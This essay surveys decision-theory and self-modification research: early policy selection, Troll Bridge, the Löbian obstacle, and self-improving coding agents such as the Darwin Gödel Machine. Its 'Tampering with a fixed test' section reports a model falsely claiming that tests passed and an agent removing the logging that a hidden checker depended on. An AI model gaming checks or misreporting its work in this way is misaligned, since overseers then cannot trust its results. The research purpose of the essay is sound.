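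Early selection avoids the loss if *f*(*n*) is well below *g*(*n*), for example if the selector is stage 10 and the predictor can reach stage 100. The predictor can then repeat the whole computation that selects the policy, so it responds to whichever program the selector chose. The selector does not yet know what is in the box and expects the contents to depend on its choice, so it selects a program that takes one box. If *f*(*n*) were above *g*(*n*), the selector could work out what was in the box, and it would select a program that takes both.

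The best program depends on the predictor's exact rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is at least 95 per cent likely, the selector does best with a program that one-boxes with a probability just above that. This earns about 50 dollars more on average than always one-boxing. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to the probability of one-boxing, each percentage point of two-boxing costs 10,000 dollars and gains only 10, so the selector chooses a program that always one-boxes.

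This solution depends on logical inductors being able to come to trust a predictor that uses a stronger logic than their own. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that acts only on proofs has more trouble. It would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. There is probably no time that meets both conditions.

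### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

When Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, an agent that selects its policy early will pay as long as the inductor can't compute the digit by stage *f*(*n*). It will pay even if it has computed the digit by stage *n*.

The two problems, which Demski distinguishes in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), give the agent different reasons to accept the policy at the later stage. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that follows the early policy ends up richer. In the mugging, the agent that pays ends up poorer, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether that gain is worth the payment depends on the probabilities the agent starts from. Demski suggests that a good theory might use a different mechanism for each type, with firm guarantees for the first and a rougher compromise for the second. Early policy selection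 uses the same mechanism for both.

A reader of that essay doubted whether an agent could recognise a logical mugging. An agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it cannot prove that the answer is more than a few steps away. This is a serious difficulty for agents that rely on proofs. A logical inductor can judge from experience that digits of this kind take a long time to compute, and the reader accepted that this might be enough.

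### Too early and too late

If *f* grows more slowly, the agent pays in more of these cases, because an earlier selector has computed fewer digits. But the selector's beliefs then take longer to become sensible. With a base-2 logarithm, the selector reaches stage 30 at about problem one billion. If *f* is the logarithm of the logarithm, it does so only at a problem whose number has 323 million digits. Demski's results all concern the agent's long-run behavior, which a slow *f* postpones. He calls the method a dirty trick and says it offers no guidance on choosing *f*.

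Choosing at the first stage would not work either. In a comment on the original proposal, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings from the start and decide as soon as it detected one. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor to detect them.

Demski's example of a prime number suggests that there may be no clear boundary between too little thought and too much. In the example, Omega picks a ten-digit number at random and asks the agent for 10 dollars if it is not prime. If it is prime, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 10 dollars otherwise. If the selector assigns probability *p* to the number being prime, the paying policy has an expected value of 110*p* − 10 dollars.

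| What the selector has worked out | Probability of "prime" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.5 | 45 |
| How common ten-digit primes are | about 0.045 | about −5 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number | about 0.17 | about 8.50 |
| That some other number divides it | 0 | −10 |

The selector's choice changes with each piece of knowledge, and it isn't obvious which row it should decide from. Most people would reject the first row because the selector knows too little and the last because it decides too late, but the two remaining rows lead to different choices.

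Information can also reach the agent before any selector can choose. Demski imagines a creator who inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. A selector that is still unsure whether the agent will exist chooses to plant. But a designer may reasonably supply the inductor with axioms about the agent, or with sensor readings, from which it can infer that the agent exists. The selector must then choose before the inductor infers this, and a small *f*(*n*) may not be early enough.

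*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, comes closest to a rule for what the selector should learn first. It considers an agent facing a mugging that depends on one random bit. The agent can gain 2 dollars if the bit is 1 and is asked to pay 1 dollar if it is 0. Before choosing a policy, it may look at a second bit that matches the first 75 per cent of the time. If it always pays, it earns 50 cents on average. If it looks first and adopts the paying policy only when the second bit is 1, it earns an average of ½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1), or 62.5 cents.

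Looking helps only if Omega holds the second bit fixed when it works out what the agent would have done if the first bit had been different. If Omega varies both bits, the agent should choose its policy before looking. More generally, the essay proves for ordinary probabilities that if the predictor holds certain facts fixed, an agent never loses, on average, by learning them before it selects a policy.

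This rule is hard to apply to a logical coin. If a particular digit of π were different, much other mathematics would have to be different too, and it is unclear which of the agent's computations Omega should then alter. Two inductors that both know the true digit could receive different rewards merely because one of them computes π by a method that Omega overlooks. The essay concludes that such a problem is unfair. Even where the rule does apply, *f* is a poor tool for following it. Because *f* sets only how long the inductor runs, the inductor may learn facts the predictor varies before it learns many of the facts the predictor holds fixed.

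### Troll Bridge

A slower *f* at least helps in the long run in the problems so far, but it does not in Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent can cross a bridge or stay put. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on an exploration round, and otherwise leaves it alone. Staying is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0. The agent should therefore cross whenever it is not exploring.

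An agent that starts out wary of the bridge has an obvious problem, because it crosses only when exploring and the bridge then always explodes. But Demski argues that an agent with sensible initial beliefs will also end up refusing to cross, an idea he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat.

1. Suppose that by stage *f*(*n*) the inductor has a proof that crossing leads to 0.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses all the same. Either it is exploring, or the selected policy told it to cross.
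3. If *n* is large enough, the early table respects the proof and values crossing at 0, which is less than 5. The selected policy therefore does not cross, so the agent must be exploring.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, crossing leads to 0.

The agent can follow this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and from then on it crosses only when exploring. Each of those crossings ends in an explosion, so its experience never contradicts the proof.

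A small *f*(*n*) delays this outcome, since an early enough selector has not yet found the proof. But any *f* that keeps growing eventually reaches the stage where the proof appears. If that is stage 1,000 and *f* is the base-2 logarithm, the agent stops crossing at a problem whose number has 302 digits. An *f* that stopped growing before that stage would avoid the proof, but the selector's beliefs would also stop improving.

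Demski presents this as a proof sketch that he had not checked in detail. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted it in a comment, especially the phrase "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem. He suggested considering an inductor where one trader holds 90 per cent of the initial wealth and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money at once if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as it finds a proof. He could see how the argument might fail if the inductor instead moves towards certainty quickly but not immediately, and he agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

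His later essay *Troll Bridge* gives fuller proofs for related agents and again credits the results to Eisenstat. In one version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and it crosses if it ever becomes certain that it will not. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A safe crossing is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, yet the agent stays even if an explosion is worth only minus one millionth. It has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, so it assigns probability zero to crossing safely. The essay also claims that an agent that uses logical induction to choose its actions directly might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. It omits the proof of this claim, so the argument about early policy selection still depends on the original sketch.

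People also disagree about whether refusing is a mistake. One reader found the reasoning sane because an agent that crosses only when it has proved its own logic consistent must have an inconsistent logic, so it should stay off the bridge. Demski replies with a chess analogy. A player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it, and who thinks so only because he has rejected it, will never find out what the move leads to. Demski expects few real cases like Troll Bridge and uses it mainly to test accounts of how an agent should reason about actions it does not take.

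Some changes to the agent block the argument. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski allows the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it crossed to differ from what it can prove about crossing. A proof that crossing leads to disaster then no longer guarantees that the agent will refuse to cross, so step 3 fails. Another change limits how many bets each trader can make, so the inductor may still doubt a statement after proving it. This second change is fragile because it works only because of a defect in the agent's beliefs, and removing that defect would bring the problem back.

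### Letting the agent decide how long to think

Wei Dai had suggested in January 2011 that the agent itself should choose when to select its policy. He called the idea UDT 2 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He started from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between agent A, which has 10¹⁰⁰ computation steps, and agent B, which has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A and learn A's move. B then treats that move as fixed and defects. Dai thought that A should instead turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. B would then have a reason to become K too, even if it had already simulated A.

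A UDT 2 agent therefore chooses both which program to become and how long to wait before becoming it. In Dai's sketch, a module that estimates logical probabilities runs continuously, and the agent interrupts it at intervals to get its estimate of the expected utility of becoming each possible program now. One of these programs lets the module run for another period and then repeats the query. The agent becomes whichever program has the highest estimate.

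In some problems, an agent does better if it considers how long it takes to decide. In one of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then, although the real agent may use 10²⁰⁰ steps. UDT 2 can treat a slow answer as a disadvantage. Demski's algorithm, taken literally, runs the inductor to stage *n* before the program acts, so it could miss Omega's deadline even with a program that always takes one box.

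When Christiano asked what distinguished early policy selection from UDT 2, Demski answered that his method, unlike UDT 2, has a precise definition and is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by *f*. He did not think it solved any problem on which UDT 2 would be expected to fail. His 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, brings the two closer together, since a selector that must choose at a fixed early stage can choose a policy of thinking longer before settling on a strategy.

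In both methods, however, the decision to wait depends on early beliefs. UDT 2 works well only if those beliefs accurately reflect how unreliable they are. If the module wildly overvalues some program at the first interruption, the agent becomes that program at once, before better estimates can expose the error. When Dai reposted the idea, he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

### Adding earlier selectors

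Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in a comment on Demski's proposal whether the agent could use more stages. It would first run the inductor to stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of stage *f*(*n*), which it would then use to decide how to use Pₙ. With base-2 logarithms and *n* equal to 2⁶⁴, the agent would use its stage 6 beliefs to decide how to use its stage 64 beliefs, and then use those to choose the final policy. It could leave most questions to stage 64 and decide at stage 6 only those it would already know too much about by stage 64.

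Demski replied that it seemed better in principle to respect human intuitions about which things to be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much information, he said, may hand control to entities that humans do not think exist. For instance, a selector that has not yet ruled out some imaginary powerful being might choose a policy of obeying it, and the designer would lose her influence over the successor. But if an agent takes too much information into account, it may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

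Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem and had tried some nested schemes, told Ngo that additional stages give more protection against learning something too soon but also give power to sillier selectors, and that the designer still has to decide how fast *f* should grow. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable. A selector is "too early" if it has not learned enough and "too late" if it has learned too much, so finding the right point requires knowing in advance which information to use. One could know this only by luck or after thinking about everything.

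His essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) also argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on all the information, the agent has already lost the benefit of choosing early. If it doesn't, the agent is deciding from some earlier state of belief. This is a good argument against a rule that would work for every agent in every environment, but, as Soto accepts, some rules may still work well in the situations an agent is likely to meet. Demski similarly wrote at the end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that he would be surprised by a principled way to choose *f*, but also by a proof that there was nothing formal to say about it.

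A reader of Soto's essay proposed a simpler division, in which the agent takes account of everything it computes and is updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent could think for as long as it liked before choosing a policy and would not need *f*. It would refuse to pay in a mugging with a logical coin, but the reader accepted this because such muggings are probably rare. Soto doubted that the line between computing and observing was sharp. He also thought that bargaining could produce situations equivalent to the mugging, since an agent that works out how its opponent will behave may end up giving in to an opponent that committed first.

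Bargaining also affects the choice of *f*. If two agents each want the other to respond to their policy, each has a reason to choose first, and so to use an earlier selector. Demski describes the result as a race to make the least informed decision. The earlier each agent chooses, the less it understands about the other, and if both commit to being aggressive, they end up in the conflict each had hoped to avoid.

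## Deciding what the selected policy may change

If the candidates in early policy selection can be any programs at all, the selected policy can discard the process that selected it. Demski concedes that it then matters little which beliefs the agent feeds into the selected program, because the program could ignore them and run its own inductor. It could also rebuild the early stage that chose it, with or without changes, or write another program and hand control to it.

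In the algorithm as Demski first presents it, a program can do this only within a single problem. The agent selects a new program each time, so one that goes wrong in problem 1,024 can't affect problem 1,025. To study self-replacement, he therefore changes the set-up so that the early stage chooses one policy for a whole sequence of observations and actions. Each observation may include the beliefs of an inductor that has run further. The early stage never chooses again, so it can influence later actions only through what it wrote into the policy.

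A ban on self-modification would therefore not keep the selector in charge. A policy that never changes its own code still makes every later decision, and it consults the selector only if it contains an instruction to do so. A ban does make it easier for the selector to know what it is handing control to.

### Son of X

In agent foundations, "Son of X" means the agent that X would turn itself into if it could. Garrabrant has argued that this is the same idea as updateless choice under logical uncertainty. When a limited agent chooses the program it will run once it has more computing power, the later agent is its "son" and also follows a policy that the limited agent chose in advance. On this view, early policy selection produces the son of whatever decision procedure the early stage uses.

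The best-understood example is the son of a causal decision theorist, meaning the successor it would write for itself. Soares and Fallenstein worked out that this successor still does badly in problems that began before the change. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will then face Newcomb's problem twice, with one predictor that scanned it at 6 a.m. and another that will scan its successor at 8 a.m. The rewrite can affect only the second prediction, so the agent writes a successor that takes one box if the scan came after 7 and both boxes if it came before. If both predictors are accurate, this successor earns $1,001,000, while an agent built from the start to always take one box would earn $2,000,000.

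The causal agent would do better to install a successor that always takes one box only if the earlier predictor revises its prediction when the successor appears. If the prediction stands, the causal agent sees no gain in leaving 1,000 dollars behind. In an online discussion of this example, one participant objected that the agent should install such a successor, but agreed that the objection had assumed the prediction would be revised.

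Garrabrant dislikes reasoning about such agents for two reasons. First, the reasoning is opaque, because one has to work out what X will turn into and then reason about the result, which one probably understands much less well than X. In the example, the definition of causal decision theory doesn't mention 7 o'clock, and one finds the rule about it only by working through the agent's choice. Second, he finds the concept unmotivated, since anyone with a good reason to want such an agent would describe it directly rather than as what X turns into.

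A commenter replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. The commenter agreed that theorists should think about X itself, but did not see why an opaque successor would make X bad to build.

The reply handles the causal agent well. Someone who thinks the 7 o'clock rule is a mistake already has a reason to distrust causal decision theory, whether or not the agent can rewrite itself. The reply also agrees with Everitt and colleagues' theorem that an exactly optimal agent chooses only equally good successors. The reply is weaker for an agent that people trust because its individual decisions have been good so far. For instance, the nearly optimal agents of Tětek and colleagues can perform well for dozens of steps and still end up with successors that earn nothing. People often trust a system's ordinary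 decisions because they can notice a bad one and reverse it, and a choice of successor may remove that chance.

### The imitation conjecture

Demski suspects that a policy chosen for a whole sequence would seldom have reason to replace itself. If the policy finds that a rival program would do better from then on, it can look up the inductor's beliefs about what the rival would do in the same position and do that, instead of handing over control. He thinks someone could probably prove a result along these lines, but he does not prove one, and he expects that a proof would need a limit on how long a policy may run.

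Suppose each policy is limited to 100 computation steps per decision. It can easily imitate a rival that needs 80 steps, because the inductor has done far more computation than that and has probably settled the rival's output, so the policy can just read it. A rival that needs 10,000 steps may be better because it thinks further ahead, but the policy cannot run it, and the inductor may have no reliable belief about its output. The policy then has a reason to replace itself with the rival.

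The budget must therefore apply to replacements too. If the agent enforces it only when the early stage selects a policy, a 100-step policy can install a 10,000-step program as its first action. The policy must also be unable to edit whatever enforces the budget.

Demski sets aside two kinds of case. The first is plain code optimisation. If a policy takes 90 steps to compute an action that a tidier version computes in 30, imitating the tidier version produces the same action but does not save the 60 steps. In the second, Omega offers a large reward for self-modification itself. An agent that only imitates the new program does not get the reward, because it has not modified itself.

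The second exception may cover more than fanciful rewards. In Wei Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, the program K cooperates only if both players turn themselves into K. It would not cooperate with a policy that merely copied its moves. The conjecture is most plausible where others respond to what an agent does, regardless of which program produces its behaviour.

A proof would also leave the selector with a policy that Demski calls "locked-in". A clever policy might search for better rivals and borrow their strategies, but a less clever one might never look, and he would want an analysis of how the policy decides. He would find an agent more compelling if it could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming into conflict with itself, but he doubts that early selection will provide one.

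### Limiting what the successor can come to believe

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes a limit meant to keep a successor learning, which a limit on running time does not ensure. The current version of the paper, titled *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, shows how an agent rewarded for richer hypotheses can modify itself in ways that destroy its ability to generalise.

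Wang and colleagues measure the richness of a set of rules mainly by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least *k*" can label any single number yes or no. They cannot label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no, so their VC dimension is 1.

The central theorem concerns the sets of rules that an agent could reach through edits allowed by its utility function. In the original version, the agent keeps its guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the data look like, exactly when a single finite limit bounds the VC dimension of every reachable set. A later version corrects this condition by requiring a finite VC dimension for all the reachable rules pooled into one set. A set that contains a single rule has VC dimension 0, so an agent that moves from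 one such set to another stays at 0. But if it can reach every possible rule this way, the pooled set has unbounded VC dimension, and a designer who checked each proposed successor separately would miss the problem.

To stay under a ceiling, Wang and colleagues give the agent a rule with two gates. It may accept an edit only if

- its error on a separate set of *n* validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ, and
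- its new rules belong to a family, fixed before anyone looks at those examples, whose VC dimension is at most *K*.

Here τ is a margin that the designer chooses, and ε is a likely upper bound on the gap between validation error and true error for every rule in the family. The bound ε is proportional to the square root of (*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*, where δ is the accepted chance that this bound fails. If the constant of proportionality were 1, then with *K* = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, ε would be about 0.036. With τ set to one percentage point, an edit would have to cut the validation error by about 8.2 points. With a million examples, the required cut would fall to 1.7 points.

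With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least the margin τ, which limits how many edits the agent can accept. For example, if the agent starts with an error of 30 per cent and the best rule in its family has an error of 10 per cent, it can accept at most 20 edits with a margin of one percentage point.

Restricting the agent to a family of rules creates a form of lock-in. If the best rule lies outside the family, the agent will never adopt it, however much evidence it sees. Even inside the family, the agent may stop early. The original version guarantees a final result close to the best rule in the whole family, but the later version guarantees only a result close to the best rule in the last set the agent accepted.

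The numerical experiments compare the two gates with policies that keep enlarging the hypothesis set. In one experiment, the gated agent accepted a few early edits and then stopped. Its test loss was lower than that of the other policies, whose results worsened as their hypotheses became more complex. Wang and colleagues call those policies "destructive", so the comparison illustrates the theorem but does not show how often a self-modifying agent would behave this way.

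A cap is still needed without the reward for richness, because an agent may enlarge its hypothesis set for other reasons. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn, and the later version acknowledges that modern neural networks often succeed far beyond what such worst-case bounds predict. But it argues that there is less reason to expect this of a learner that can keep changing its own hypothesis set.

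A cap on richness also doesn't prevent every harmful edit. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can lose the ability to learn a simple class of rules by moving itself to a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Their example is the threshold rules above, which have a VC dimension of only 1.

The agent may also edit the gates. In the later version, the guarantee holds only if the gates stay fixed or every permitted change to them preserves the same cap. Otherwise, an agent seeking higher utility may have a reason to weaken them. Any safeguard for the gates would then need its own protection, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved this regress. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, corrections such as training from human feedback, written constitutions and red-teaming could lose their effect on an agent whose edits have no cap.

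### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools that run shell commands and edit files. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, with a preference for agents that have high scores and few working offspring.
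2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

Each parent acts as a selector and each new agent as its successor. The successor does not replace the parent, which stays in the archive and always has some chance of being picked again.

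The agents could change their prompts, tools and ways of working, but not the language model, the archive or the method of picking parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that the design could in principle let agents rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this out because training a model takes so much computation.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts, then has a language model choose the best. The gains did not depend entirely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks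 and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. Gains also carried over unevenly between the benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

Two comparison runs show what the design contributed. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad edit made later improvements harder.

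Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent. The validation gate of Wang and colleagues would have rejected any edit that raised the measured error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues could keep such agents because they ran all of them in a sandbox and used none of them outside it. A selector that must put its successor in charge at once cannot keep a weaker agent in a sandbox to see whether its descendants improve.

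### Tampering with a fixed test

In a separate experiment, the same system tried to fix a fault in the language model. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the agent's code insert markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. A hidden program then searched for these markers in the model's own text, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, and it could earn the second point only if the program found no imitation.

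Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions forbade changing the markers. The underlying fault remained, but the checking program could no longer detect invented tool calls.

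The agents could not edit the checking program or see how it worked. Hiding it helped, since agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. But the program relied on a log that the agents' own code produced, and they could edit that code. A designer who wants a trustworthy test therefore has to protect the test and everything it depends on.

This is only one case, and the researchers noticed it. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced. But the case shows that an agent can pass a fixed test through a change that defeats the test's purpose, without planning to escape control.

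### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves more of the improvement procedure fixed than its description suggests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that it removes the need for a fixed, handcrafted agent to design the others. But *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, points out that people wrote the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change, and that the agents cannot alter it.

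They therefore built a version in which one editable program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program and can also rewrite itself.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and methods for the task | editable | editable |
| Step that decides what to change next | fixed | editable |
| Choice of parent | fixed | fixed in the main experiments |
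| Tasks and scoring | fixed | fixed |
| Language model | fixed | fixed |

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one. The gains were clearer outside programming, on tasks such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on test tasks the agents had not seen.

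| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same system, with the original meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Same system, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The scores of zero in paper review exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The editable improvement procedure therefore did about as well as a fixed one that human engineers had adapted to each task.

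The researchers also moved evolved agents to an unrelated task, grading answers to mathematical olympiad problems. They gave each system 50 iterations and kept the meta agent fixed throughout. The median score rose by 0.62 when they transferred only the evolved meta agent, and by 0.10 when they transferred only the evolved task agent. The system had therefore learned something general about how to improve agents. The evolved meta agents kept records of past scores and notes on which changes had worked, although nobody had designed these features.

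This is the best evidence so far that a successor can get better at producing successors. It isn't evidence of runaway improvement, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim it is. When they let the whole system go on improving at maths grading for 200 iterations, the transferred agents reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant.

The researchers kept the parent selection method and the scoring fixed, partly for stability and safety, and they accept that this limits how far the system can change itself. In preliminary experiments, they also let agents edit the parent selection method. The agents never saw the final test tasks, but the researchers note that an agent could still game the scores used during the run.

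Other recent systems set different limits on what can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with Gödel Agent, an earlier system that can also edit its own modification procedure. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve as having an editable "Meta-Skill" that governs how the agent analyses its failures, divides its budget and proposes revisions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead changes how the search is guided. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it measures the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. A search guided by such a measure can favour an agent that scores poorly itself but has successful descendants.

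The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes furthest, because it changes the evaluators along with the agents. The motive, according to another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), is that earlier systems depend on a fixed test remaining valid however much the agents improve. Changing the test avoids locking in an outdated standard, but it makes a rising score harder to interpret. The agents may have improved, or the evaluators may have become easier to satisfy.

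## Checking a successor by proof

Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine passed its test by removing the code that the test relied on. A proof is harder to defeat in this way because it covers every case its assumptions allow, not just the ones someone tested. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that the successor will achieve the goal. In the simplest version, the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

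### Trusting actions one cannot predict

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They start from the *Vingean principle* that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The selector therefore can't check each action in advance and has to reason about the successor more abstractly.

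The Alignment Forum's entry on *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched possible games and so had good reason to believe it was trying to win. Likewise, the selector's proof can refer to the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "whatever action the successor takes, the goal will be achieved".

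Backward induction, an ordinary planning method, starts with the last decision and works back to the first, so the planner has to settle every later choice before making the first one. A proof can establish a general statement without going through each case, which is why researchers turned to proofs for checking successors.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons. It might be Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with some facts about the agent's surroundings added. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and □A for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. Löb's theorem, which also drives the Troll Bridge argument, is

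If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if A has a proof in T, then A is true" only when it can prove A. This is surprising, because anyone who trusts T would accept that sentence for every A. But when A is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to the claim that T has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. If T could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

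Now let a selector M₁ consider building a successor M₂. Both have the goal G, reason in T and act only on proof.

1. M₁ can read M₂'s code, so it can prove that M₂ will take an action *b* only if T proves "if M₂ takes *b*, then G".
2. M₁ needs to prove that G will follow whatever M₂ does.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, M₁ needs □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every action *b*. In other words, it needs "whatever my successor proves about its actions is true".
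4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given *b* only if it already proves *b* → G.
5. M₁ would therefore have to establish *b* → G separately for every action open to M₂, including those M₂ would reject.

M₁ wanted to delegate that work, and the Vingean principle implies that M₁ often can't do it itself. So M₁ does not build M₂. Making M₂ less intelligent would not help, because the problem is that the two agents use the same theory.

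An agent faces the same difficulty when it considers its own future. In the workshop summary *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (2015), Demski reports that most proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement prefer to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will be safe if they keep running.

A commenter on Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) proposed that M₁ check only that M₂ has the same restrictions and will pass them on, which M₁ could verify by reading M₂'s code. M₁ would then require only that M₂ have a certain form, rather than a proof that M₂ achieves G. Whoever wrote that rule would have to know that the form was good enough. The commenter also recognised that no later agent could improve its basic logic. This is a form of lock-in, since the first designer's choice of T would bind every generation.

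### Acting on the knowledge that a proof exists

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simpler case, in which M₁ builds an assistant that only proves theorems in T. A proof of A would permit M₁ to act. The assistant reports that it has proved A, but M₁ learns only □A from this and cannot infer A. M₁ has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

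An agent faces the same problem with its own notes. Demski imagines an agent that runs out of memory and writes a theorem that was hard to prove in a notebook. A week later, the agent can deduce from the entry that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

One remedy is to change the rule for acting so that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof of □A permits it too. The agent still never infers A from □A, so it avoids contradiction. But Weaver points out two gaps. The agent might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof, without being able to prove "A(*n*) for every *n*".

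No consistent theory that includes PA can always take that last step. Let T be such a theory, and let A(*n*) mean that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T proves that, for every *n*, A(*n*) has a proof in T. If *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check confirms this. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(*n*). If T could go on to conclude "A(*n*) for every *n*", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

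Weaver closes both gaps by adding the notion of an *assertible* statement, one that has a perfect justification. The agent may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The enlarged theory can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the axioms of the original theory are true, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. An agent that is allowed to act on assertible statements can therefore use its assistant's results without checking them.

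This works because M₁ still decides on every action. Weaver notes that a designer could keep the successor in this role by letting it think but not act. A successor that acts by itself is a harder case, since M₁ has to approve all its future judgements in advance.

### A chain that runs out

Löb's theorem allows a stronger theory to prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every statement A. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on.

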